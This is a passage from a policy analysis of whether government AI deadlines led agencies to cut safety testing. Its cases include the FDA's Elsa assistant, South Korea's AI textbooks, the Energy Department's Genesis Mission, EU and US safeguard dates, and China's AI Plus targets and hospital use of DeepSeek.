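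Testing may have slowed some systems, but the officials whom Steckler interviewed blamed the purchasing process for the missed deadline. Replicator had no budget of its own, so its managers had to use the armed services' money and existing contracts. One office managed the Switchblade's aircraft and another managed its munition. American factories were also short of capacity. The gap between the thousands of drones on order and the hundreds delivered shows a problem with contracts or production, whether or not testing also caused delays.

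Replicator is therefore only weak evidence that deadlines cause corner-cutting. Officials seem to have chosen some systems too soon, but testers found faults in the trials, which continued as the deadline approached. When it arrived, the Pentagon accepted fewer systems than planned. Even this judgement is provisional because of the secrecy around the programme. Members of Congress complained that they could not get basic information about it, and nobody outside the Pentagon can compare the tests officials planned with those they carried out.

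The Pentagon responded by giving the work to a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which has two years to deliver working prototypes. American intelligence agencies regard 2027 as a possible date for Chinese action against Taiwan, so a delay is now more likely to have consequences. The new group also has less support from testers than its predecessor, Replicator. DOT&E had 126 authorised posts for most of Replicator's two years and now has fewer. If testers find fewer faults in the next group of drones, the Pentagon will need to show that this is because the drones are better and not just because there are fewer testers.

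## Civilian agencies: dates for launching AI and dates for safeguards

The Pentagon still has a small independent office to test its weapons. Civilian agencies often decide for themselves whether an AI tool is ready, and the person who decides may be the one who promised the launch date. The FDA's commissioner was in that position in May 2025, when he gave his agency until 30 June to start using an AI assistant in all its centres.

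### The FDA's assistant arrives four weeks early

Martin Makary took over the FDA in late March and wanted it to stop holding panels about AI and start using it. On 8 May, the agency announced its first AI-assisted scientific review, and Makary set the June launch date. The FDA launched the assistant, called Elsa, 25 days later, on 2 June. McKay (2025) reports in *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training And Accuracy Concerns* that one lawyer who represents drug companies had not expected the agency to meet the date.

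Elsa runs on Anthropic's language model Claude. FDA staff can use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels, write code and choose which factories to inspect first. In its launch announcement, the FDA called the pilot with its scientific reviewers "very successful", but it gave no error rate and did not say how many reviewers had taken part. The public evidence was mostly about speed. One reviewer said that tasks that had taken three days now took minutes.

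To learn whether the faster work was also accurate, the agency would have to compare Elsa's answers with those of experts on the same documents. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School recommended this kind of test in BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*. The FDA may have done it privately. In draft guidance in January 2025, the agency had advised drug companies to explain how their AI models were developed and to assess the risks in seven steps. Lisa Dwyer, a former deputy chief of staff at the agency, told McKay that she hoped and assumed the FDA had followed that process itself.

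Staff gave conflicting accounts of how well Elsa worked. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that, according to two senior officials, Elsa had named the previous commissioner as the current one and had also named a chief counsel who left in 2021. The model's information ended in April 2024, which explains the first mistake but not the second. A reviewer who uploaded test reports and asked questions about them had a much better experience and found only two minor mistakes. Other employees told the news site STAT that the launch was rushed and that Elsa struggled with simple tasks. In July, CNN reported that some current and former employees had seen it cite studies that did not exist.

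These accounts are compatible if Elsa is more reliable when it works from a document than when it answers from memory. Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, first said that Elsa "can't hallucinate", meaning invent facts, because it had to cite its sources. He later told Regulatory Focus' *FDA* (2025) that this applied only when staff used it with document libraries, and that otherwise it could invent things like any other language model. Even the narrower claim was too strong. Rodman pointed out that models which look things up still make mistakes, and that the remaining ones can be harder to notice. A citation helps only if the reviewer checks that the cited document supports the sentence.

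The agency's main protection was therefore its staff. Walsh said that several people look at any work before the FDA releases it, and the agency told employees to verify Elsa's answers. But Rodman noted that people tend to trust AI systems. The FDA was also losing many of the employees who might have caught a mistake. The health secretary had announced 3,500 layoffs there in March 2025, and the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

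No employee in these accounts pointed to a drug decision that Elsa got wrong. This is only mildly reassuring, because harm from a hasty drug approval can take years to appear, and lawyers told McKay that they might never learn whether AI had influenced a decision.

Walsh promised new features within 30 days of his June talk, and in December 2025 the FDA announced plans to use AI agents in product reviews and inspections. By the following July, Makary and Walsh, who had promised the date, had both left, so other people would have to deal with any faults that emerged later. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, quotes the AI specialist Tala Fakhouri as saying it was unclear who now led the agency's AI work.

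The launch looks hurried, and Makary's impatience explains this better than the deadline does. Anthony Lee, who leads a union chapter covering 9,000 FDA workers, told McKay that many employees began their training only in the week of the launch. The agency still had 28 days left, so it could have trained people first and met the deadline. Makary had also made AI a priority before he set the date. The deadline may still have encouraged him by giving him something to beat, since he boasted at the launch that Elsa was "ahead of schedule and under budget".

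### South Korea's AI textbooks

The South Korean education ministry had far more time but still ran short. In February 2023, it announced that AI textbooks, meant to adapt lessons to each pupil, would enter schools from 2025, beginning with mathematics, English and computing. The ministry wanted South Korea to be the first country to introduce them throughout its public schools, according to the research report *AI 디지털교과서 검정 체제 개선 및 개발 확산 지원 연구 보고서* (윤, 박 and colleagues, 2023).

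South Korea's state auditors later examined how the ministry made that decision. Asia Economy's *Board of Audit and Inspection* summarises their findings, published in December 2025. Officials settled on the plan in seven internal meetings. They held 22 more meetings and workshops around the public announcements, but did not ask pupils, parents or teachers whether or when to introduce the books, or whether to make them compulsory. The ministry invited publishers to develop the books in August 2023 but did not supply key technical standards until December, and publishers then had to redesign their systems.

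By October 2024, the education minister, Lee Ju-ho, considered it too late to change the date. He said the approval process would decide the publishers for 2025 by the end of November, "so changes are not possible", as quoted in Asia Economy's *Lee Ju-ho "Plan to Prepare AI Digital Textbook Curriculum Adjustment Proposal"*. A committee of experts and teachers did review the books for content and technical quality, and passed 76 of them, Asia Economy reported that November. The ministry also removed some subjects from its longer-term plan.

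The last check before the launch was a trial of the finished system in schools. The ministry planned it for 22 January to 21 February 2025, moved the start to early February, and finally held it from 17 to 28 February, without delaying the start of the school year in March. Asia Economy's *AI Textbook Pilot Operation Date Changed Three Times*, which used documents from a member of parliament, reported that schools were still choosing books and the ministry was still negotiating prices with publishers. Publishers' applications to take part reached the ministry on the day the trial was first supposed to begin.

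As often happens when testing comes last, the delay shortened the trial, from a month to 12 days including a weekend. The time scheduled for repairing faults before lessons began also fell, from more than a week to almost none.

Even the full month would not have been a demanding test. In the planned load test, each regional education office was to connect 200 accounts at once. South Korea has 17 such offices, so if all of them had connected at the same moment, the total would have been 3,400 accounts, fewer than the 3,849 schools that had adopted the books by mid-February. The test could show whether an office's equipment was fast enough, but not whether the system could handle thousands of classes. The final trials of HealthCare.gov had the same weakness.

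The auditors criticised the ministry for having no pilot at all. They wanted it to find out whether a new kind of textbook was effective before introducing it, when the results could still have changed its decision. They probably weren't counting the February trial, which was held after schools had already chosen the software, to check whether it worked. A World Bank article, *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms*, describes trials of prototypes in selected schools, but as part of an evaluation system that the ministry was still designing.

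Shortening the February trial was corner-cutting under the definition used here, because nobody had shown that the software had become safer. But the ministry had limited how many schools any faults could affect. In January 2025, it replaced its plan to make the books compulsory with a one-year voluntary trial, according to Scroll.in (2025). About a third of schools took part. Opposition in parliament led to this change, so politicians reduced a risk that the ministry's own reviewers had let through.

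Teachers and pupils encountered software faults, factual errors and clumsy design in class, according to Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea*. The auditors found that between March and May, on average, 8.1% of pupils in participating schools used the books on more than ten days, and 60% never opened them. Of 513 teachers they surveyed in July, 85.5% had never used the books or had given up on them. The most common reason, given by 53%, was that the books were merely digital copies of paper textbooks. A longer technical trial would have caught some software faults, but only a trial in real lessons could have revealed this problem.

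In a survey by the publishers and their trade association, more than 75% of teachers who actively used the textbooks found them helpful, according to Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025). But these teachers had chosen to keep using the books, and they were a small minority in the auditors' survey. The publishers also had large investments to protect.

On 4 August 2025, five months after the launch, the National Assembly voted to reclassify the books as "educational material" (Financial News' *AI Textbook, Ultimately Loses Textbook Status* (2025)). The auditors did not publish their audit until four months later, so it cannot have been the reason. Party politics played a large part. The textbooks were a central project of President Yoon Suk-yeol, who lost office in April after declaring martial law, and the opposing Democratic Party won the presidency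 in June. However, even before the launch, members of that party had complained about the lack of preparation. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation quotes one of them, Ko Min-jung, as wanting schools to decide only after pilot projects had tested the books.

In Daegu, many pupils did not use the AI digital textbooks their schools had adopted. During a parliamentary inspection in October 2025, Baek Seung-a, a Democratic member, said that 98.9% of the city's schools had adopted the books, compared with an average of 29.5% elsewhere. But only 14.2% of pupils in the third year of primary school and 7% in the first year of high school logged in, according to 진 (2025), in *대구 AIDT 채택률 1위 ‘강제 논란’*. Baek argued that schools would not have adopted the books so widely without pressure. Her party opposed the project, but her figures came from the education ministry.

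### What the Genesis Mission had shown by its date

The Energy Department demonstrated the Genesis Mission platform in a recorded video at a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026, a month before the deadline in President Trump's order. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that some of the audience were disappointed to see a recording, while others were glad to see anything after several delays. In the video, a user picked a commercial AI model, created an access key and started work. The platform would also provide national laboratory data and AI agents that run simulations. The main technical achievement was single sign-on, which lets people from many institutions use the same system.

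Whether this fulfilled the order depends on how strictly one reads it. The order required the Energy Secretary to seek to demonstrate an "initial operating capability" for at least one scientific challenge. The video mostly showed how researchers would reach their tools, and the 278 teams that won awards that day had not yet received access.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, had already claimed a success. In May, its scientists twice dropped a test vehicle called Aires Tide from 32,000 feet over Utah. They had designed it with AI and supercomputers and made it partly by 3D printing. NNSA (2026) called it "the first tangible demonstration of the platform" and said development had been seven times faster than by traditional methods. But the agency might have been able to build Aires Tide without the joint platform,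 because the designers used two of the agency's own flagship supercomputers and other laboratories were still working on the shared sign-on around that time.

The department met its deadline about three months early if the target is read generously, but it may still not have met it in July under a strict reading. Like other vague targets, this one left officials little reason to skip a test.

The schedule was also less tight than it looks, because part of the work was under way before the 270 days began. The department had launched the platform's foundation, a network called the American Science Cloud, in October 2025, according to ESnet, which runs the laboratories' data network. Lockwood, who keeps detailed notes on scientific computing, records that Congress provided $40 million for the American Science Cloud four months before Trump announced Genesis.

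The order gave the Energy Secretary 120 days, until 24 March 2026, to plan how to bring in outside data with suitable protection against cyberattacks. In February, Darío Gil, the mission's director, said that his teams used AI to attack their own systems and then improved the defences, and that he had already seen this built into early demonstrations (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, 2026). In July, the department's chief AI officer, Conner Prochaska, said of its long-standing rules, "We don't go around those just for the sake of speed" (FedScoop, *Energy Department’s CIO office is here to ‘feed’ the Genesis Mission team*, 2026). The nuclear agency also announced that summer that its first cloud system had been authorised (FedScoop, 2026).

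The people who made these statements were also responsible for delivering the platform, and none of the statements included results. Gil did not say how many attacks had succeeded or whether his teams had fixed the weaknesses before July. The department's inspector general was less confident. A month after Trump signed the order, the inspector general warned that the department lacked a department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General (2025) also urged active planning to keep enough staff with technical skills. The annual report that Trump requested from the Secretary may not include the missing information. The White House specified that it should cover the platform's status, users, partnerships and scientific results, but did not ask for security test results or a count of incidents.

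There is no sign that the department dropped a test to meet the date, though little evidence is public. A recorded demonstration may have helped, because it let officials show progress without exposing the system to outside users. Giving researchers access is riskier. By November, the mission had 297 projects across 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), and any of them could misuse the system or bring in compromised data. The order set no date for opening the platform to all of them, so the department could have taken longer to do so without missing a deadline.

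Money may limit the testing more than time does. Both houses of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office, and Gil said the mission was "limited by funding" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Gil also disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

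### How governments kept their safeguard dates

The main American deadline for AI safeguards has moved by 16 months. In March 2024, under President Biden, the White House Office of Management and Budget ordered agencies to protect people from AI that could affect their rights or safety. By 1 December 2024, agencies had to assess each such system's likely effects, test it in realistic conditions and monitor it, or stop using it. An agency that could not meet the deadline for a particular system could ask for up to one more year. Its chief AI officer could also waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct important work.

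In April 2025, under President Trump, the budget office replaced these rules. It kept testing, impact assessments and monitoring as minimum protections for what it now called "high-impact" AI, but gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to comply. Under the old rules, an agency with the longest possible extension would have had to comply by December 2025, four months earlier.

It is hard to class an agency as having simply met or missed the April 2026 date, because it might have tested one system properly, waived a requirement for another and switched off a third. The chief AI officers who grant waivers are also responsible for promoting AI in their agencies, which gives them a conflict of interest. A waiver can be justified, but using one to meet the date does not protect anyone.

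The European Union also postponed its high-risk rules by 16 months, but it kept the AI Act's dates for the first bans and for the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. These were easier to introduce because a company can obey a ban by not selling something and can add a notice to a chatbot in a few days. Companies were waiting for technical standards on how to comply with the high-risk rules, and the European standards bodies were late in delivering them.

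Government deadlines that concern neither a launch nor a safeguard offer a rough check on how punctual agencies are in general. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws that the administration considered too strict. One of its deadlines gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of such laws. Agencies missed dates under this order too, although it had the president's support and required mostly legal analysis and paperwork, so a missed safeguard date is not by itself a sign that officials care little about safety.

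### Do governments keep launch dates more often?

At first sight, they do. The table leaves out the April 2026 date for the reason given above, and lists the Korean school trial as a safeguard because the trial was meant to find faults before the launch.

| Date | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's Elsa, 30 June 2025 | Launch | Launched 28 days early |
| Korean AI textbooks, March 2025 | Launch | On time, but voluntary |
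| Genesis demonstration, 21 August 2026 | Launch | Shown 30 days early, on video |
| Korean school trial, 22 January 2025 | Safeguard | Began 26 days late and lasted 12 days instead of a month |
| US minimum protections, 1 December 2024 | Safeguard | Replaced by a date in April 2026 |
| EU bans, February 2025 | Safeguard | Kept |
| EU high-risk rules, 2 August 2026 | Safeguard | Postponed by 16 months |
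| EU duty to disclose AI, August 2026 | Safeguard | Kept |

Governments kept all three launch dates but only two of the five safeguard dates. With so few cases, this could easily be chance. If the type of date made no difference, all three launches would be among the five dates kept about 18% of the time (10 of 56 possible combinations). The Pentagon missed its dates for the chatbot Grok and for the Replicator drones. Including them gives three of five launches and two of five safeguards, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in favour of launches half the time. The evidence for a difference is even weaker than these figures suggest, because the dates are not independent. Three of the five safeguard dates come from a single European law, and two of the original eight dates belong to the same Korean project.

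The difference between launch dates and safeguard dates also depends on how they are counted. Officials can keep a launch date by launching less, as the Korean ministry did when it made its textbooks voluntary and the Energy Department did when it showed a video. Lawmakers could keep a safeguard date by applying the safeguard to fewer systems at first, and the EU did roughly that when it kept the easier parts of the AI Act on schedule. If the Act is counted as one partly kept promise, and the Korean textbooks as a failure to introduce them in all schools, there is little difference between the two kinds of date.

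Launch dates may also be easier to keep because officials set them once work is under way. Makary announced his after a pilot, when the FDA already had a working tool. The Genesis order came after the department had started on the American Science Cloud. By contrast, European lawmakers set the date for high-risk AI two years ahead, and thousands of companies they did not control had to prepare for it. If officials usually promise a launch only when they are fairly sure of it, they will meet most of their launch dates even if they give safety the same priority.

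A change of government explains only part of the American delay. The Trump administration wanted fewer obstacles to AI and replaced its predecessor's rules within three months of taking office, but it kept many protections that it could have abolished. The European postponement followed no comparable change, although voters had elected a new Parliament in 2024. In South Korea, new leaders acted against an AI launch rather than a safeguard, so political opposition can evidently undo either kind of promise.

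The Korean textbooks are the fairest comparison because the same ministry was responsible for both the trial and the launch of the same product, in the same few months. It repeatedly postponed the trial but never the launch. The launch was harder to move, though, because a school can start a trial on any day but can hardly change textbooks mid-term. Missing March could have meant waiting until the autumn or the following year. The ministry also could not have held the trial in January, because schools were still choosing their books. It could have used the voluntary year to test the books in a few hundred schools first, but it let nearly 4,000 schools begin after less than two weeks of trial.

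## China's AI adoption targets in local government and hospitals

Under AI Plus, the State Council's plan of August 2025, Chinese officials are to raise the penetration of smart devices and AI agents above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Their task is much vaguer than that of South Korea's education ministry, which had to put one product into schools by a set date. Chinese officials can largely decide what to install and where. They could count new phones towards such a target, or software that helps diagnose patients, which carries very different risks.

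### What the 70% refers to

The 70% target in the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025) covers applications such as new smart devices and AI agents. It does not require 70% of Chinese people to use AI, though people often assume it does. The government's English summary, China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), has the same meaning. Other accounts have changed the target. Lin's *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (2025), written for a state newspaper, describes it as 70% adoption of AI applications in six priority areas. Singer's *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (2025) treats the 2030 figure as a share of large parts of the economy.

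Specialists also disagree about whether the rate covers the six areas or the whole economy. For *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese with a background in law or policy. They gave different answers, and most added that the text was unclear.

The State Council did not specify how to measure penetration, and the choice of method could decide whether a place meets the 70% target. Suppose a county has 100 offices of equal size, and 75 of them install an AI assistant that a tenth of their staff use. Penetration is 75% if counted by office but 7.5% if counted by employee. Huanqiu's *重大部署!中国“人工智能+”行动“路线图”来了* reports that the official list of smart devices includes phones, computers, home appliances, wearable devices and connected cars, so the county might also pass 70% without installing anything.

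Shanghai has already turned AI Plus into goals for manufacturers. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市智能终端产业高质量发展行动方案* (2025) sets targets of at least ten million AI computers, ten million AI phones and ten million other new AI devices by 2027. Factories can meet these targets without any hospital or government office changing how it makes decisions.

### How a central target reaches a county

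China has five levels of government: the centre, provinces, cities, counties and townships. Officials at each level compete for promotion, and their superiors judge them partly on how well they carry out central priorities. In what Sheehan calls "call and response", the centre announces a priority in general terms, and local officials can expect better assessments and faster promotion for almost anything they do to advance it. After the 2017 AI plan, for example, a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into a fund for AI companies, and a police branch in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people through security cameras, which could lead to wrongful arrests.

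Government bodies began responding to AI Plus within weeks. The energy and transport ministries issued their own plans, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, and the transport plan set its own 2027 goal. In October 2025, the Hunan Provincial People's Government issued *The Implementation Plan for Implementing the State Council's "Artificial Intelligence+" Action* (2025). Under the plan, provincial departments lead each task and city governments must help carry it out. Hunan wants about 50 industry-specific AI models and 200 typical uses by 2027.

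Lower levels of government set goals that are easier to count. The Jiangsu Provincial Government wants around 100 advanced industrial AI agents, 100 datasets and at least 100 model users by 2027, and at least 10,000 factories to assess their own use of AI. The Nanjing Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's notice *关于组织开展“人工智能+”典型应用场景征集工作的通知*, which cites the State Council, invited officials across the province to nominate projects as showcases, giving offices that want their projects chosen a reason to start something visible.

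Chongqing, a province-level city, added a financial incentive. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) lets state-owned firms count qualifying AI research spending as profit when the city assesses their performance, so this spending does not make their managers look worse. The plan also calls for platforms to test models and agents, and for standards to judge their safety. It names the offices responsible for this work but sets no deadline or numerical target for it. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, officials will put more effort into raising the penetration rate than into this work. However, the city published an abridged text, and the missing parts could contain safety deadlines.

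Chongqing's priorities resemble those of earlier Chinese AI policies. In *The Quantitative Evaluation and Optimization Path of China's Artificial Intelligence Policies*, Zang, Ding and Li analysed national and provincial documents and found that they focused much more on economic and social development than on national security. Most of the measures supplied resources such as money or staff, while fewer created demand or shaped the rules around the technology.

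### Do lower governments raise the target?

Target amplification means that each lower level of government raises the target it receives. The best evidence for it concerns economic growth. In *Target Setting in Tournaments*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) collected growth targets from the central government, the provinces and more than 300 cities. In the three five-year plans from 2001 to 2015, every province set a higher target than the central government, and most cities set higher targets than their provinces.

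| Year | Central growth target | Average of 27 provinces | Average of their cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 8.0% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| 2012 | 7.5% | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| 2015 | 7.0% | 8.3% | 8.7% |

Officials have no legal duty to meet these targets, which are guidelines. Li and colleagues explain why officials still try to meet them with a model in which an official's chance of promotion is their score divided by the total score of all competitors. In a simple version, the score is the growth achieved minus the target. Suppose two mayors achieve growth of 12% and 11%. With a target of 8%, they score 4 and 3, so the better one has a 57% chance of promotion. With a target of 10%, they score 2 and 1, and the chance rises to 67%. The same lead increases the chance of promotion more when the target is higher, so both mayors have a reason to work harder.

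If the target is too high, though, some officials will decide that promotion isn't worth the effort. A mayor with few competitors has a better chance of promotion and will tolerate a higher target before giving up. China has 31 provinces, but an average province has ten or eleven cities and a city has eight or nine counties, so officials at lower levels have fewer competitors and, in the model, get higher targets. Provinces with fewer cities did set higher targets, and the relationship was statistically significant in six of eight estimates.

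Cities raised provincial growth targets by less after the central government changed how it assessed officials. In May 2014, President Xi Jinping said that China must adapt to slower growth, and growth was to count for less in officials' assessments. The average gap between city and provincial growth targets fell from 2.2 percentage points in 2012 to 0.5 in 2015. How far officials raise an AI target should therefore depend on how much AI counts towards their promotion, which the published Chongqing plan does not specify.

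For AI, amplification so far looks modest.

| Government | By 2026 | By 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council | No target | Over 70% | Over 90% |
| Hunan | No target reported | Over 75% | Over 90% |
| Changsha, capital of Hunan | No target reported | Over 75% | No target reported |
| Chongqing | Over 70% | Over 80% | Over 90% |
| Fujian | No target reported | Over 70% | Over 90% |
| Sichuan | No target reported | No target reported | Over 90% |

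Chongqing wants to reach Beijing's first target a year early and then exceed it by ten points. Hunan added five points to Beijing's target, and Changsha's mayor repeated the provincial figure in Hunan Daily's *乘智而上为发展赋能* (2026). Fujian copied Beijing's numbers, according to GMT8 Press' *Fujian* (2025). No local government in the table has set a 2030 target above 90%. Sichuan chose 90% in May 2026, according to Huanqiu's *四川“人工智能+”一号创新工程* (2026), and Chongqing chose the same figure that July in *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026).

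These governments are not a representative sample of the 31 provinces. The higher numbers also have an innocent explanation, since the national rate is presumably some kind of average and richer places have to exceed it if poorer ones fall short. A target that starts at 90 percent has little room to rise, unlike growth targets, which have no natural limit. Chongqing's 2026 target may at least show how a Chinese government counts penetration, if the city publishes its method.

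Officials who fall behind on a target may do harm trying to catch up. Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) found that regions short of their growth targets built more infrastructure, sold more land and borrowed more. Between 2011 and 2019, overly optimistic targets added local debt equal to 14% of GDP. GDP growth also became a less reliable sign of how the economy was doing. The worst known case dates from 1958. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2019) links that year's unrealistic grain targets to excessive seizures of grain and more deaths. A missed AI target is unlikely to have consequences on that scale, but officials could overstate the penetration rate, just as some provinces probably understated accident deaths.

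### DeepSeek reached the hospitals first

Chinese hospitals and local government offices rushed to install AI before the State Council set its percentages. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a cheap language model that anyone could download and adapt. For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the websites and social media accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. The first announced its use of DeepSeek on 10 February, 26 days after the release date given in the paper. A month later, 33 of the 100 hospitals had announced a total of 37 systems. By the end of June, 48 hospitals had announced 58 systems. Nationwide, at least 300 hospitals were using DeepSeek for diagnosis or to support medical decisions by early March, according to The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025).

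The 70% target for 2027 cannot have caused this rush, because the State Council did not publish it until 26 August. General encouragement from Beijing may have contributed, since the slogan "AI Plus" entered the government's annual work report in 2024, as Huanqiu notes. The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *Working Plan of Shanghai Municipality for the Development of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which appeared online that March, also cited the slogan. Jiang and colleagues point to DeepSeek's low price and free licence, and to pressure on social media, where a hospital without it might look backward. Competition between hospitals could therefore explain the haste.

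Hospitals said that 35 of these 58 systems would help with diagnosis and 23 would recommend treatments or medicines. Only 21 disclosures mentioned any assessment before use, 13 gave results, and five discussed risks. None explained how the hospital had done its tests.

The hospitals that published results reported that DeepSeek was right in 90% to 100% of diagnoses. Published studies by independent researchers, which compared its answers with known diagnoses, found accuracy of 62% to 89%. The two sets of figures are hard to compare, since a hospital may have tested only one disease or chosen easier cases. The studies were also small, with a median of 21 cases. If a model gets 19 of 21 cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. None of the studies tested a system that one of these hospitals was using.

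Supporters stressed how much time the systems saved. Chen and Miao (2025), in *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals*, reported a 40-fold gain in the efficiency of patient follow-up. That is a large benefit if the follow-up is as good as before, but the figure doesn't show whether the software missed patients who were getting worse.

In a commentary for the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, a group of Chinese medical researchers called the adoption "too fast, too soon" and warned that DeepSeek's plausible but false answers could create "substantial clinical risk". One of them, the ophthalmologist Wong Tien-yin of Tsinghua University, told The Wire China that nobody had clearly defined how to train, evaluate and monitor such a model in a hospital. Wong feared that misdiagnoses could destroy trust in the technology and delay its use by years. The legal scholars Wang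 and Zhou, in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, also found the regulation insufficient and examined who would be liable for harm.

Hospitals may have tested their systems without publishing anything, and installing a model does not mean that doctors rely on it. Still, Jiang and colleagues believe that most hospitals went ahead without a comprehensive assessment, because so little time passed between the model's release and its use. If they are right, many hospitals skipped this step even though they faced no national AI deadline.

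Their survey ended two months before the State Council announced the targets, so it provides a baseline for judging them later. About 36% of the systems came with a disclosed assessment. If a repeat survey of systems introduced in 2026 and 2027 found a lower share, especially near the end of 2027, that would be some evidence of a deadline effect. A higher share would suggest that hospitals had become more careful despite the target.

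### The health targets that followed

In November 2025, the National Health Commission and four other authorities set target dates for using AI in medicine. By 2027, they want clinics and hospitals to use AI widely to support diagnosis and treatment, according to Huanqiu's *五部门联合发文促进和规范“人工智能+医疗卫生”应用发展*. By 2030, they want this support to be nearly universal in primary care, including village clinics, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025). They also expect larger hospitals to commonly use AI to read scans and support clinical decisions.

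The same authorities expect the standards for medical AI to be basically complete by 2030, according to Huanqiu's *促进规范人工智能深度融入健康服务*. Widespread use is due three years before the full set of standards, so a clinic that wants to meet the 2027 goal may have to choose a system before there is an agreed way to test it. Some standards will presumably be ready sooner, and doctors can learn from careful early use what a standards committee would not foresee.

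Scientific evidence on DeepSeek's use in medicine was still limited in 2026. Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* and found that most of it was low quality and based on simulations. Some results were good, but accuracy varied between medical specialties. Simulations cannot show how many patients a deployed system has harmed or helped.

Both the risk and the benefit of AI may be greatest in village clinics. A specialist in a famous hospital can often recognise a wrong suggestion from an AI system, while a village doctor may have nobody to ask. For the same reason, the village doctor probably makes more mistakes that a good system could catch. A trial in ordinary clinics would show which effect is larger, but it could only influence the decision on universal adoption if it came first.

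### Public AI services have to register, but hospitals face fewer checks

China reviews chatbots and similar AI services before the public can use them. Companies have to assess the security of these services and register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to Sheehan, the regulator basically blocked the wide release of language models for the first eight months of 2023. Companies then waited months for what was in effect a licence. In 2024, the regulator began moving towards simpler registration.

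That change came at least eight months before the AI Plus percentages, so the percentages did not cause it. In the August 2025 plan, the State Council told officials to "optimize" security assessment and registration. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy* lists this among the plan's main regulatory points, but "optimize" could mean fewer forms, faster decisions or better tests. The State Council also asked for stronger safeguards against false answers and biased algorithms, and for stricter or looser rules depending on the type of system, but it set no dates for any of these measures.

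To find out whether the targets have shortened the review, an investigator would need to know when each company applied, what the regulator tested and how many applications it refused. A list of approved services is not enough, because a rise in approvals after August 2025 could mean that the regulator had become less strict or that companies had submitted more or better models.

Even a strict registration process would leave a gap in the oversight of hospitals, because the 2023 rules mainly bind the companies that provide AI. Jiang and colleagues found that the rules put few direct constraints on the organisations that install it. At least 37 of the 58 hospital systems ran on private installations. A private installation can keep patients' records away from an outside company, but it makes the hospital responsible for securing and testing the software. The regulator's first concern, according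 to Sheehan, was online speech, but a model that avoids forbidden political topics can still recommend the wrong dose.

### Token projects or untested systems?

Several foreign analysts expect the targets to change little. Sheehan considers them more a gesture than a real measure. Local governments used to answer such calls with subsidies and purchases, but their revenue has fallen, and some have struggled to pay their staff and contractors. Singer argues that most AI Plus projects will stall for lack of investment, since a hospital needs months or years to fit AI into its work. Newspapers had reported an earlier nationwide push to put DeepSeek into hospitals and local governments, but the political scientist Jeffrey Ding titled his ChinAI newsletter about that wave *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*.

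Token adoption does less harm because fewer people depend on the AI. Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 patients a year, its AI suggests a wrong diagnosis for one in ten, and the doctor overlooks a tenth of these errors. If the doctor consults the AI about every patient, 100 people receive a wrong diagnosis from it. If the clinic installed it only to satisfy an inspector and uses it for 1% of patients, one person does. The risk to data does not shrink in the same way, because even unused software can give an attacker a way into the clinic's records if it is connected to them.

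A shortage of money doesn't guarantee safety, because a poor county can download a free model and save money on testing. Sheehan thinks AI Plus gives ambitious officials some political cover to experiment, because their superiors are less likely to punish a failure. The State Council asked for better rules on "trial-and-error and fault tolerance" in AI applications. Such rules could encourage officials to run honest pilots and stop them when they go wrong, or they could protect an official who skipped a test.

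The State Council told local governments to adapt the plan to their own conditions, achieve "tangible results", and introduce AI into government work in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion". These instructions discourage both empty projects and reckless ones, but compliance with them is much harder to check than compliance with a percentage target.

I think the broad 70% target is less dangerous than the health targets, since phones and household devices can account for much of it. Clinics cannot meet the health targets through consumer devices, and universal use in primary care would bring AI to patients whose doctors have the least time and training to check it. It is still unknown whether clinics will test less to meet the deadlines. Outsiders can read the plans and the hospitals' announcements, but they would need internal test reports and error records to see which checks staff skipped.

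## AI companies: release schedules, government contracts and safety testing

Clinics and ministries install models that companies have already finished. If a government deadline shortened companies' own testing, it would affect everyone who uses those models, not just the public offices that had to meet the deadline. But most governments can't order a private company to finish a model by a given day. They have to give it a reason to meet the deadline, for example by buying only from suppliers that do, or by ending subsidies for companies that fail a scheduled assessment.

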